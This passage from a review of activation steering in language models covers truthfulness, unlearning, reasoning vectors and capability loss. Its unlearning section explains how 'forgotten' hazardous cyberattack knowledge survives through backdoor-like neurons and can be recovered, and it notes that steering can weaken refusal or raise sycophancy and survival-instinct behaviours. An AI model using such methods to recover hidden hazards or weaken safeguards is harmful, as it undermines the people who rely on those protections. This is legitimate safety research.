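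The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The method raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Li and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples to find the directions. Those examples did not contain the answers to the other test questions, so the correct answers must have come from the model. The vectors made the model more likely to give a correct answer it already stored and less likely to repeat a common false belief. The method suits these questions because many of the errors are biased in the same direction, towards what people often write. Adding a fixed vector can correct a consistent bias, as in the earlier example of a model that labelled every statement false.

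This refutes the broad claim that steering can't make a model more accurate, but it provides little evidence about questions where the model hasn't learned the correct answer. Alpaca is also an old model. Later models have had much more training against popular misconceptions, so they may have less to gain from steering. Bas and Novak cite a 2025 method that adjusts the steering strength to each input and also improved results on truthfulness tests.

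How much steering can improve accuracy depends on how many facts the model holds but does not state. If a model holds the answers to 80 of 100 questions and already states 78, perfect steering could add only two correct answers. If it stated only 50, steering could add up to 30. Two teams could therefore use equally good vectors and report very different improvements.

### Admitting ignorance

A model that lacks a fact can still be truthful by saying so. Steering seems well suited to encouraging this, since readiness to say "I don't know" is a disposition. But it helps only if the model declines to answer mostly when it would otherwise be wrong. A vector that made the model decline every question would eliminate invented answers but also make the assistant useless.

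In 2024, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found evidence that models represent whether they know about something. Using sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 models, they found some features that were active for people, films, cities and songs the model knew, and others for ones it didn't. Steering with these features could make the chat model decline questions about things it knew, or invent details about unfamiliar things when it would otherwise have declined.

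Both results show that steering can override the model's own distinction between what it knows and what it doesn't. An operator wants to preserve that distinction and use it more. If the operator steers the model equally towards declining every question, the model will decline some that it would have answered correctly.

To see how large this cost could be, suppose that a model has the right answer to 60 of 100 questions and would invent an answer to the other 40. Without steering, it declines 20% of the questions it knows and 50% of those it doesn't. The table shows what happens when a vector adds 1 or 2 to the log-odds of declining:

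| Added to the log-odds | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share of given answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 20 | 71% |
| 1 | 36 | 11 | 77% |
| 2 | 21 | 5 | 82% |

At the stronger setting, the model gives three quarters fewer wrong answers, but it also answers only 21 questions correctly instead of 48. The number of wrong answers and the accuracy of the answers given both improve, so a report must also include the number of correct answers to show the loss.

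Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in a given service. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the unsteered model scores 48 − 3 × 20 = −12, while the steered model scores 3 at the weaker setting and 6 at the stronger one. If the harm and the good are equal, the unsteered model scores highest at 28, compared with 25 at the weaker setting and 16 at the stronger one.

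Steering can make a model invent more details much more easily than it can make it invent fewer. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points compared with prompting, one of their largest effects. Any model can make up details without knowledge, but to invent fewer it must recognise which details are false, and subtracting a vector that increases invention does not necessarily enable it to do so. In Raj's free-text tests, steering in either direction slightly increased invented content.

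Steering against hallucination can also have unwanted side effects, such as the political shifts that Siu and colleagues measured. Teams that use it should check for these effects. They should also count correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses separately, both on questions the model can answer and on questions it can't.

### Teaching a model what a code name means

Wang and colleagues' experiments on out-of-context reasoning provide the strongest counterexample to the narrow claim. In this kind of reasoning, a model trained on scattered observations uses what they imply to answer different kinds of questions. The study included the experiments described earlier on a trigger in the prompt, and two other parts used facts that Gemma 3 12B could not have known beforehand.

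In the first, the researchers replaced the name of a real city with a code name such as "City 12345". The training questions concerned only its distance and compass direction from other cities. For example, the model might learn that City 12345 is about 1,150 kilometres from Seoul and 7,800 kilometres from Sydney. Enough of these observations identify the city as Tokyo, although none of them names it. The researchers then asked the model which city it was, along with other factual questions about it.

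In the second part, the model saw a random six-letter name for a mathematical function and had to predict the function's output for different inputs. If the function is 3x + 2, an input of 4 gives 14. The test was to describe the function in words or code.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. They then trained single steering vectors on the same data and added each one only at the tokens of the code name. On the tests for cities, functions and a preference for risky or safe choices, the vectors did at least as well as LoRA.

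This result is partly due to a weak baseline. LoRA on all layers almost completely failed the tests for cities and functions, probably because it overfit the training questions. LoRA on one layer, a fairer comparison, did well on functions and had some success with cities, and the vectors still compared well with it.

The one-layer LoRA weights provide the evidence that fine-tuning had in effect added one constant vector. The researchers found that these weights added almost the same direction to the model's activations at every token they checked, including tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They could extract that direction and use it as a steering vector. For functions, this vector matched LoRA in the early layers, though its results varied more and it generalised less well.

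A vector supplied the model with a fact it had not learned in its original training, "City 12345 is Tokyo", so the narrow claim is false if taken literally. But the vector only had to link an unfamiliar name to a concept already well represented in the model's weights. The vector's training data contained only distances and directions, so when the steered model correctly answered which country the city is in or what people eat there, those answers must have come from the weights.

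Such a link contains little information. Picking one city out of 10,000 takes about 13 yes-or-no choices, because 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A guidebook to an invented city would require much more information, since each street and restaurant would be a separate fact with nothing in the model to link it to. The functions, like the city, required little new information. The model could already multiply by 3 and add 2, and the vector specified which operation the new name stood for.

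Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the concept and uses that representation in many tasks, so a vector that moves activations towards it improves all of them at once. They call this a fuzzy hypothesis, and some of their results complicate it. The obvious way to build such a vector is to average the model's activations on "London" and subtract its activations on the code name. That vector also worked in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from it. Vectors from separate training runs also differed considerably from each other. Training may therefore find several ways to reach the same concept, which would fit the evidence that different vectors can have the same effect.

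It is also hard to tell from a vector what fact it encodes. When the researchers translated the vectors for safe choices into vocabulary, the closest words included "cautious" and "lowering". The vectors for cities and functions gave no such readable words. An operator who downloads a vector could not rely on this check to see what a model would learn from it.

The best layer varied widely, from layer 2 for the function 3x + 2 to 15 for Tokyo and 22 for risky or safe choices. This is another reason to be cautious about Bas and Novak's single-layer results. A vector for a public figure might work much better at an earlier layer, where more of the model's computation is still to come.

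Adding the vector only where the code name appears leaves questions about other cities unsteered, which avoids the main problem with a fixed push. But the system must detect the name and choose the right vector. A company with 500 internal code names could need 500 vectors, each with its own training data. If the company already knows what the names mean, it can put the relevant definition in the prompt, and it can use retrieval when the answer depends on a whole document.

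These experiments used one model and did not test whether a vector can store a body of unrelated facts. They support a narrower limit than the original claim. A trained vector can link a new name to something already familiar to the model, but the experiments provide no evidence that it can supply the facts the model lacks about something unfamiliar.

### Hiding a fact and removing it

A public assistant might be safer without detailed knowledge of cyberattacks or biological weapons, so some operators want models that lack it. Researchers have developed unlearning methods, which try to remove such knowledge while preserving the rest. Most of these methods edit the model's weights.

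Steering can imitate unlearning by suppressing features linked to a dangerous topic. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested this. Its abstract reports that changing several features at once could suppress several topics, but with unwanted side effects similar to or larger than those of an established unlearning method. The paper concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening on them would have to improve to match methods based on fine-tuning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) makes a more favourable claim for a version that holds features at a set value only when a condition is met.

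Even perfect feature steering would only hide the knowledge. The weights stay the same, so the model can state the facts again once someone switches the steering off. Users of a hosted service can't switch it off, and hiding a fact may be enough against ordinary questions. Steering gives no protection if the operator releases the weights, because anyone can then run the model without the added vector.

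Unlearning that edits a model's weights often hides knowledge too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. None of these methods was activation steering, so the result does not measure steering's effects, but it is a reason to test whether knowledge that seems to be missing is only hidden.

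Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes how researchers tested 23 models with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with a cyberattack. On the standard version of the test, the models seemed to have forgotten the material. Their accuracy fell towards the level of guessing, while their general performance changed little. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

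The unlearning methods that scored best on the standard test left a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about cybersecurity but still responded weakly to other text. Their output added noise that disrupted the model's choice of answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect.

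Each of these neurons adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a context-dependent steering vector. On that view, unlearning had built something like conditional steering into the weights, with a push that becomes large when the topic is cybersecurity. The knowledge survived because the push only interfered with its use.

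By contrast, models trained with other methods seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. One of these methods was gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. These methods also did more damage to performance on unrelated text.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found one reason why cleanly removing a fact from a model is difficult. Making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and the same neuron can contribute to unrelated facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Suppressing it to hide the tool could weaken the model's answer about the Gospel's author, while other neurons might still supply enough of the tool's name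 to identify it.

According to Infobae, the researchers suspect that a method that truly erased dangerous knowledge might do badly on current tests, because it would also damage knowledge of related topics. They suggest separating the dangerous information during training. They did not test whether the 14 models could help anyone carry out an attack, and ranking a correct answer first among a few options is much easier than explaining how to use it. The other nine models may also have kept some of the knowledge, since failing this test does not prove that a fact is gone.

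Comparing the probabilities a model gives to candidate answers could also help a team that wants to make the model more truthful. Suppose a model states the right answer to only 50 of 100 questions but gives the correct answer the highest probability on 80. Some of those 80 will be lucky guesses, but the difference suggests that the model stores correct answers that steering could bring out. If the two counts are nearly equal, the team probably needs to supply the missing facts from outside the model.

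## Reasoning

Steering a model for a purpose other than reasoning tends to lower its mathematics scores, by about 10 points on average in Raj's tests. Steering aimed at reasoning can raise them, in one case by more than 60 points. The vector may trigger a procedure the model already has, such as working step by step, or it may change the length or style of the reasoning. Both explanations are consistent with the narrow claim that steering cannot supply a skill the model did not learn in training.

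### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii and colleagues, revised February 2026) measures how much of the benefit of reasoning training a few vectors can provide. The researchers used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept every weight fixed, added a vector at each layer that started at zero, and trained only these vectors by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers.

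The model writes 16 answers to each problem. The advantage of an answer, a, is its reward, r, minus the average reward for that problem, b:

a = r − b

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of 16 answers to a problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training then changes the vectors to make the correct answers more likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training. This kind of training can therefore only reinforce solutions the model already finds some of the time.

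The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks: the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, tokens sampled at random by probability | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, always the most likely token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Trained vectors at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
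| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 26.4% |

When the untrained model and both trained versions sampled tokens at random, the vectors recovered about 97% of full fine-tuning's gain over the untrained model in Qwen and 96% in Llama. The Qwen vectors contain about 100,000 numbers, compared with about 7 billion weights in the model.

But random sampling is a weak baseline, because it sometimes picks unlikely tokens that ruin a calculation. Always picking the most likely token raised the untrained Llama model's score by 9.8 points, two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Much of the vectors' effect in Llama may therefore have come from making the model choose its most likely tokens more often. Against this better baseline, the vectors recovered 95% of the fine-tuning gain in Qwen and 88% in Llama, where that gain was only 4.9 points.

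A vector applied only at Qwen's last layer scored 29.4%, achieving about half of the full gain over random sampling. This vector mainly makes the model more likely to open with "To", and the word alone gives about three quarters of the gain. Starting each answer with "To" raised Qwen's accuracy by 10 to 11 points. The word probably helps because it leads into phrases such as "To solve this", after which the model tends to write out a solution.

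In Llama, the favoured opening was "Step", and the last-layer vector helped less. When Llama always picked the most likely token, starting with "Step" worked better than adding the vector. This may be because the vector keeps making the same words more likely after the opening, when they are no longer useful.

Vectors at earlier layers improved scores more. Qwen scored 40.1% with its best single vector, at layer 16. A vector at the second-to-last layer also made "To" more likely, but it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution" too, along with line breaks and comment markers that often come before a calculation. The exact direction seemed to matter, because when the researchers trained new vectors at right angles to the originals at layers 14 and 15, neither did as well. Mathematics vectors may therefore be less interchangeable than the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues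 studied.

### Moving vectors to another model

Sinii and colleagues also transferred sets of trained vectors between related models of the same size. They scored each transfer by dividing the gain it produced by the gain from the receiving model's own vectors. If a model's own vectors raised its accuracy from 20% to 40%, a score of 0.55 would mean the transferred vectors raised it to 31%.

| Family | From base to instruct model | From instruct to base model |
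|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions. Vectors from base models transferred better in all three families. Transfers involving the mathematics models were less predictable. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.74 in the 7B base model but −0.34 in the instruct model, where they reduced accuracy. An operator who updates a model therefore can't assume that the old vectors will still help, even if the new model has the same size and layers.

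### Triggering step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often makes it more accurate. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether feature steering can have the same effect without the prompt. The researchers gave each model 1,000 school mathematics questions, asking once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at the start of each answer into features. They looked for the features that differed most between the two prompts, tested them individually and chose those that improved accuracy. They then raised a chosen feature only at the first token of the answer.

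The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each:

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, steered | GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | GPQA, direct | GPQA, steered | GPQA, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 41.9% | 44.9% | 19.7% |
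| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 32.8% | 27.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% | 24.4% |

Steering one token raised GSM8K accuracy by 25 to 66 points over a direct prompt. The gains are large partly because the direct prompt made the models answer almost at once, with Llama 3.1 8B using an average of only 17 tokens. The step-by-step prompt did better than steering in five of the six models, by 22 points in Gemma 3 12B, but steering produced shorter answers in most models, such as 53 tokens instead of 268 in Llama 3.3 70B. Using both together improved on the step-by-step prompt alone by less than 5 points, so a model that already reasons before answering has little to gain from steering.

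On GPQA, steering lowered accuracy in four of the six models, which He and colleagues suggest is because the test depends less on multi-step reasoning. But with the step-by-step prompt, five of the models scored below 25%, the level expected from guessing, and poor reasoning alone would not usually push scores that low. In three models, the answers to this prompt averaged 495 to 510 tokens and varied little in length, which suggests that a limit near 512 tokens cut many of them off before they reached a conclusion. If so, the GPQA results are weak evidence about whether triggering reasoning helps with hard science questions.

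The feature seems to respond to more than the style of a step-by-step answer. When the researchers asked the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore" but without calculating anything, the feature was less active than with the direct prompt. In Qwen3 4B, suppressing the top 25 features cut accuracy under the step-by-step prompt from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the answers stayed long. Suppressing that many features throughout the prompt and answer might also damage the model more generally.

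A CAA vector made from the same two prompts worked less reliably. It raised Llama 3.1 8B to 68.4% on GSM8K but Gemma 3 4B only to 16.2%. It had no effect on Qwen3 4B. A team that tried only this vector on Qwen3 4B could have wrongly concluded that steering cannot trigger reasoning in that model.

### Reasoning skills in base models

Thinking models are trained to reason at length before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that reasoning a base model can already do. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer while a thinking model processes the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, a sparse autoencoder identifies the kind of reasoning the thinking model is doing, such as checking a result. The hybrid then adds a trained steering vector for that kind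 of reasoning to the base model's activations. Each hybrid has only 5 to 15 such vectors.

The researchers measured the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

Recovery depended on how the thinking model had learned to reason. Two of the thinking models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5 32B, which scored about 61% on the MATH-500 benchmark. One learned through reinforcement learning and scored 95.8%, and its hybrid scored 81.8%. The other learned through distillation, or imitating a stronger model's solutions. It scored 97.5%, but its hybrid scored only 66.4%. Across three mathematics tests, recovery averaged about 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four distilled ones.

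Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use procedures it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could also mean that their method failed to find suitable vectors. The high recovery in Sinii and colleagues' experiments is consistent with the conclusion about reinforcement learning.

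Choosing the right vector mattered. In two models trained by reinforcement learning, picking the kind of reasoning at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse.

The hybrid still gets a lot of help, because the thinking model determines when to steer and which vector to use. These choices could in principle carry enough information to dictate correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors applied to 5% to 12% of tokens can't. In a 300-token answer with steering at 10% of tokens, 30 choices among 15 vectors carry as much information as about 117 yes-or-no choices, more than enough to specify a number. The vectors stand for general steps such as checking, so they probably don't encode answers, but the experiment can't show that the base model would reason as well without guidance. An operator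 would also have to run the thinking model throughout, which removes most of the practical reason to steer the base model.

### Shortening the reasoning

Long reasoning takes time and money, and some of it doesn't change the answer. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) found that Qwen3 1.7B already had the right answer before about 43% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt, and that the extra check left that answer unchanged 97% of the time. Vitenko used steering to make a model continue with its solution instead of stopping to doubt it.

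Vitenko used one model that describes an activation in words and another that turns a description back into an activation. At 35 points where a solution was about to turn to doubt, he replaced the description's prediction of doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue. He averaged the resulting changes in activation into one vector and added it at paragraph breaks, at a relative strength of 1.

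On GSM8K, this saved 45.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On MATH-500, it saved 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. The loss on MATH-500 grew with difficulty, from zero at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest. On 128 competition problems, the 1.7B model lost 7 points and switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers.

Instructing the model to be concise was a strong alternative to steering. It cut token use by 34.9% on GSM8K with almost no change in accuracy. On the 322 questions that the model did not reliably solve, the instruction raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while steering made no clear difference.

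A fixed vector affects useful and useless checks alike. Vitenko trained a probe that predicted fairly well when a check was about to correct a wrong answer, but two attempts to steer more selectively did not improve the balance between length and accuracy. Some checks are valuable even after an answer seems settled. Stopping the model after it had given the same answer four times in a row lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting it continue.

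The vector also transferred to larger Qwen3 models, although their activations contain more numbers. Vitenko ran the same text through the original model and each larger one, then fitted a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's. After he tuned the strength for each model, the mapped vector reduced token use by 30% to 35% on 400 mathematics questions in models of 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. Accuracy on those questions fell by less than 1 point, but it fell by 3.2 to 5.6 points on competition problems, so greater model size did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

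*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi et al., 2025) proposed a more direct method, which makes the vector from long and short versions of the same reasoning. The method also calculates a maximum strength from a limit on how much the model's token probabilities may change. *Steer2Edit* (2026) tested it on Qwen3 4B Thinking and found essentially no change in length or accuracy on any dataset, because the calculated strength was too low. The vector might still work at a higher strength than this rule allows.

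### Choosing better steps

Steering can also improve a model that already reasons at length, if the vector depends on the state of the solution. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*. In 200 mathematics problems, they found points where the model was unsure how to begin the next step. The model wrote 32 possible steps at each point, and a judge model labelled the ones that made progress. The difference in average activations between steps that made progress and steps that didn't gave a direction. They grouped these directions by the model's state and stored several vectors for each group.

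On a new problem, the method acts only when the model is unusually uncertain. It finds the most similar group, picks one of that group's vectors at random and adds it until the step ends, more strongly when the model is more uncertain. In Qwen3 4B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 65.9% to 69.7%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts rose from 72.4% to 79.8%.

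Some of these benchmarks are small. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the share with a correct answer in four attempts rose from 70.0% to 83.3%, which is only four more problems. But the score also improved on every other benchmark, and in Qwen3 1.7B. The model generated the useful steps itself, while the judge contributed outside information about which ones to prefer.

### Capability claims in *Science*

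*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026, reported that steering improved performance as well as changing tone and attitude. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) described the method in an early version, *Aggregate and conquer*. They train a predictor at each layer to recognise a concept from labelled prompts, find the direction in activation space that most affects its predictions, and add that direction to the model's activations. The predictor can be non-linear, but the steering is still addition. In the early version, they steered towards human languages, programming languages, science subjects and Shakespearean English.

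UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) describes a published study that steered 512 concepts and improved performance on narrow tasks, such as translating code from Python to C++. Finding a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one GPU. The university gives no scores for the translation task, so we can't tell from its account how large the improvement was.

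A vector for C++ might help by making the model write C++ more consistently, or by getting it to apply rules of the language that it would otherwise neglect. Both explanations assume the model has already learned C++, since a few hundred labelled prompts are far too few to teach a programming language. The researchers interpret their results the same way, writing that "the models know more than they express in responses".

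### The test for a new skill

To show that steering had created a skill, researchers would need to find problems that the steered model solves but the unsteered model fails, however often it tries and however they phrase the prompt. Testing the unsteered model once on each problem isn't enough. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem will usually fail on its first attempt, but it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Steering that raises the chance per attempt to 50% makes the model much more useful without giving it a new ability.

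None of these studies passes that test. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because steering let the model solve more problems within four attempts. But four attempts are too few to show that the unsteered model could never solve the additional problems. Wang and colleagues' vectors taught a model which function a code name stood for, but the model could already do the arithmetic.

Two results suggest a limit to what steering vectors can add to a model's reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B solved none of the AIME 2025 problems before or after Sinii and colleagues trained it, whether they trained vectors at every layer or all the weights. Reinforcement learning had few or no correct solutions to reinforce on problems that hard. The distilled models are a more direct test. If Venhoff and colleagues are right that distillation taught these models new procedures, vectors mostly failed to give the base models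 those procedures, even though the researchers trained the vectors on the thinking models' next tokens.

Some gains came without training a vector. Sinii and colleagues needed rewards, and Venhoff and colleagues needed a thinking model to imitate, but Zhang and colleagues got their vectors by averaging activations. He and colleagues used a feature from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations rather than to solve problems. A team whose model already reasons well when prompted may therefore have little reason to train a vector, especially since prompting usually worked at least as well as steering in the direct comparisons.

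## How strongly a model can be steered before it gets worse

Raising the steering strength usually produces more of the wanted behaviour and more capability loss, but the two grow at different rates. Suppose a vector raises a politeness score by 10, 18 and 20 points at strengths of 1, 2 and 3, while accuracy on unrelated questions falls by 1, 4 and 15 points. An operator who can accept a loss of 3 points should use strength 1, and one who can accept 5 should use strength 2. Moving from strength 2 to strength 3 would add only 2 points of politeness and lower accuracy by another 11.

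The usable range of steering strengths runs from the weakest that has a worthwhile effect to the strongest that degrades the model no more than the operator can accept. Some steering vectors have no usable strength. A team can easily overestimate the range, because when it tries many settings, it will tend to pick one that did well partly by luck.

### Choosing a setting within a loss budget

Raj dealt with this problem by choosing settings on one set of questions and testing them on another. The study used CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Steering each model towards and away from each behaviour gives 56 cases. Raj followed the same steps in every case:

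1. Choose the layer. Raj tried every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, then searched the nine layers around the most responsive one at strengths from −2 to 2. Only the change in behaviour counted at this stage.
2. Choose the strength. At that layer, Raj took the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping within a loss budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The budget covered three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a passage).
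3. Freeze the layer and strength.
4. Test the frozen setting on new questions about the behaviour and new questions from the benchmarks. A failure did not lead to another choice.

The budget applies to a pessimistic estimate of the loss. For each benchmark k, Raj calculated a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy and took its lower end, Lₖ. A strength fits a budget of ε if

min(L₁, L₂, L₃) ≥ −ε

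For example, if accuracy falls by 1 point and the interval for the change runs from −2.4 to 0.4, the steering strength is acceptable under a 3-point limit on the loss but not under a 1-point limit. Taking the minimum across benchmarks prevents a gain on one from hiding a loss on another.

A setting survived the final test if the behaviour still clearly changed in the intended direction and all three benchmarks still met the budget:

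| Budget | Cases with a nonzero strength | Behaviour still changed | Benchmarks within budget | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

These percentages exclude cases where no strength was both useful and within budget. With a 1-point budget, 32 of the 56 cases were excluded, so only 16% of all cases produced a setting that survived. That share was 71% with a 3-point budget and 77% with a 5-point budget.

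With a 1-point limit on accuracy loss, almost every setting still changed the behaviour, and the failures were on the benchmarks. Raj cautions that these failures may partly reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real damage. If steering corrects 45 answers out of 1,500 and spoils 45 others, accuracy doesn't change, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about −1.2 points, so the setting fails. With the same rate of changed answers, a team would need about 9,000 questions to bring the lower end up to −0.5. A 1-point limit is therefore hard to enforce with benchmarks of ordinary size.

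The results also varied between models. In Qwen, 12 of 14 settings stayed within a 3-point budget, but only 8 of 14 did in Mistral. The best layers were between 11 and 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and between 17 and 19 in Qwen, which has 28. Raj chose the layer before looking at capability, so another layer might have given a slightly weaker effect with much less damage to capability.

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the behaviours, with an average gain of 0.001 compared with 0.124 for the CAA vectors. Random vectors scaled to disrupt the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vectors did also had almost no effect. The gains therefore come from the direction that CAA finds rather than from disturbing the model in general.

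### Losses on tests outside the budget

A budget protects only the abilities it covers. The average fall of 10.24 points on GSM8K came from the 3-point settings, whose budget did not cover mathematics. Only 14 of the 56 cases gave evidence of a fall on their own, and averaging all 56 reduces the uncertainty less than averaging independent cases would, because every case used the same 64 problems.

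One likely reason for the larger loss on GSM8K is that it requires the model to write out a solution, while the three protected benchmarks only require it to choose between given answers. If steering added a 0.1% chance at each token of an error that makes the final answer wrong, about 10% of otherwise correct 100-token solutions would fail.

The models also became slightly worse at predicting the next token in ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which rose by 6.63% on average on Wikipedia articles. The rank correlation with relative strength was 0.82 for this increase and 0.57 for the drop in GSM8K performance. A high relative strength is therefore a useful warning, but a team still needs to test the abilities its users rely on.

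### Multiple-choice answers and free text

Raj also tested the 3-point settings for three behaviours in free text. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without knowing which model or setting had produced it:

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
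| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering could weaken refusal but did not strengthen it, and most safety teams need stronger refusal.

Unfamiliar questions don't seem to explain why hallucination rose in both directions. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which Raj had not used to make or tune the vectors, the same settings moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. The format probably matters more, because a multiple-choice score measures whether one given answer becomes more likely than another, and the model may never write either of them in its own reply.

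Free text also revealed failures that a one-letter answer can't show. In Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 answers steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 steered towards hallucination did not finish, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj removed these prompts before scoring, so the table leaves out some of the worst results. Raj also did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

Changing the topic weakened the effect too. Raj made new sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, then did the reverse. The answers moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but the shift was statistically clear in only 9. In the nine cases where the vector had clearly worked on its own topic, a median of 46.5% of the gain carried over to the other topic.

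### Feature steering at its default strength

Performance can drop much further when nobody sets a limit on the acceptable loss. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a feature-steering tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish the two sets, and chooses a value for each feature.

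The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B towards 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the behaviour and coherence of each answer out of 5:

| Condition | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for the behaviour | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
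| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than the prompt did, but accuracy was about 20 points lower than with the prompt in the small model and 13.5 points lower in the large one. Accuracy fell most for behaviours that academic questions don't normally call for. In the 8B model, it was 32.2% with steering towards humour and 24.7%, about what guessing would give, with steering towards an educational tone, compared with 60.8% with steering towards concise answers.

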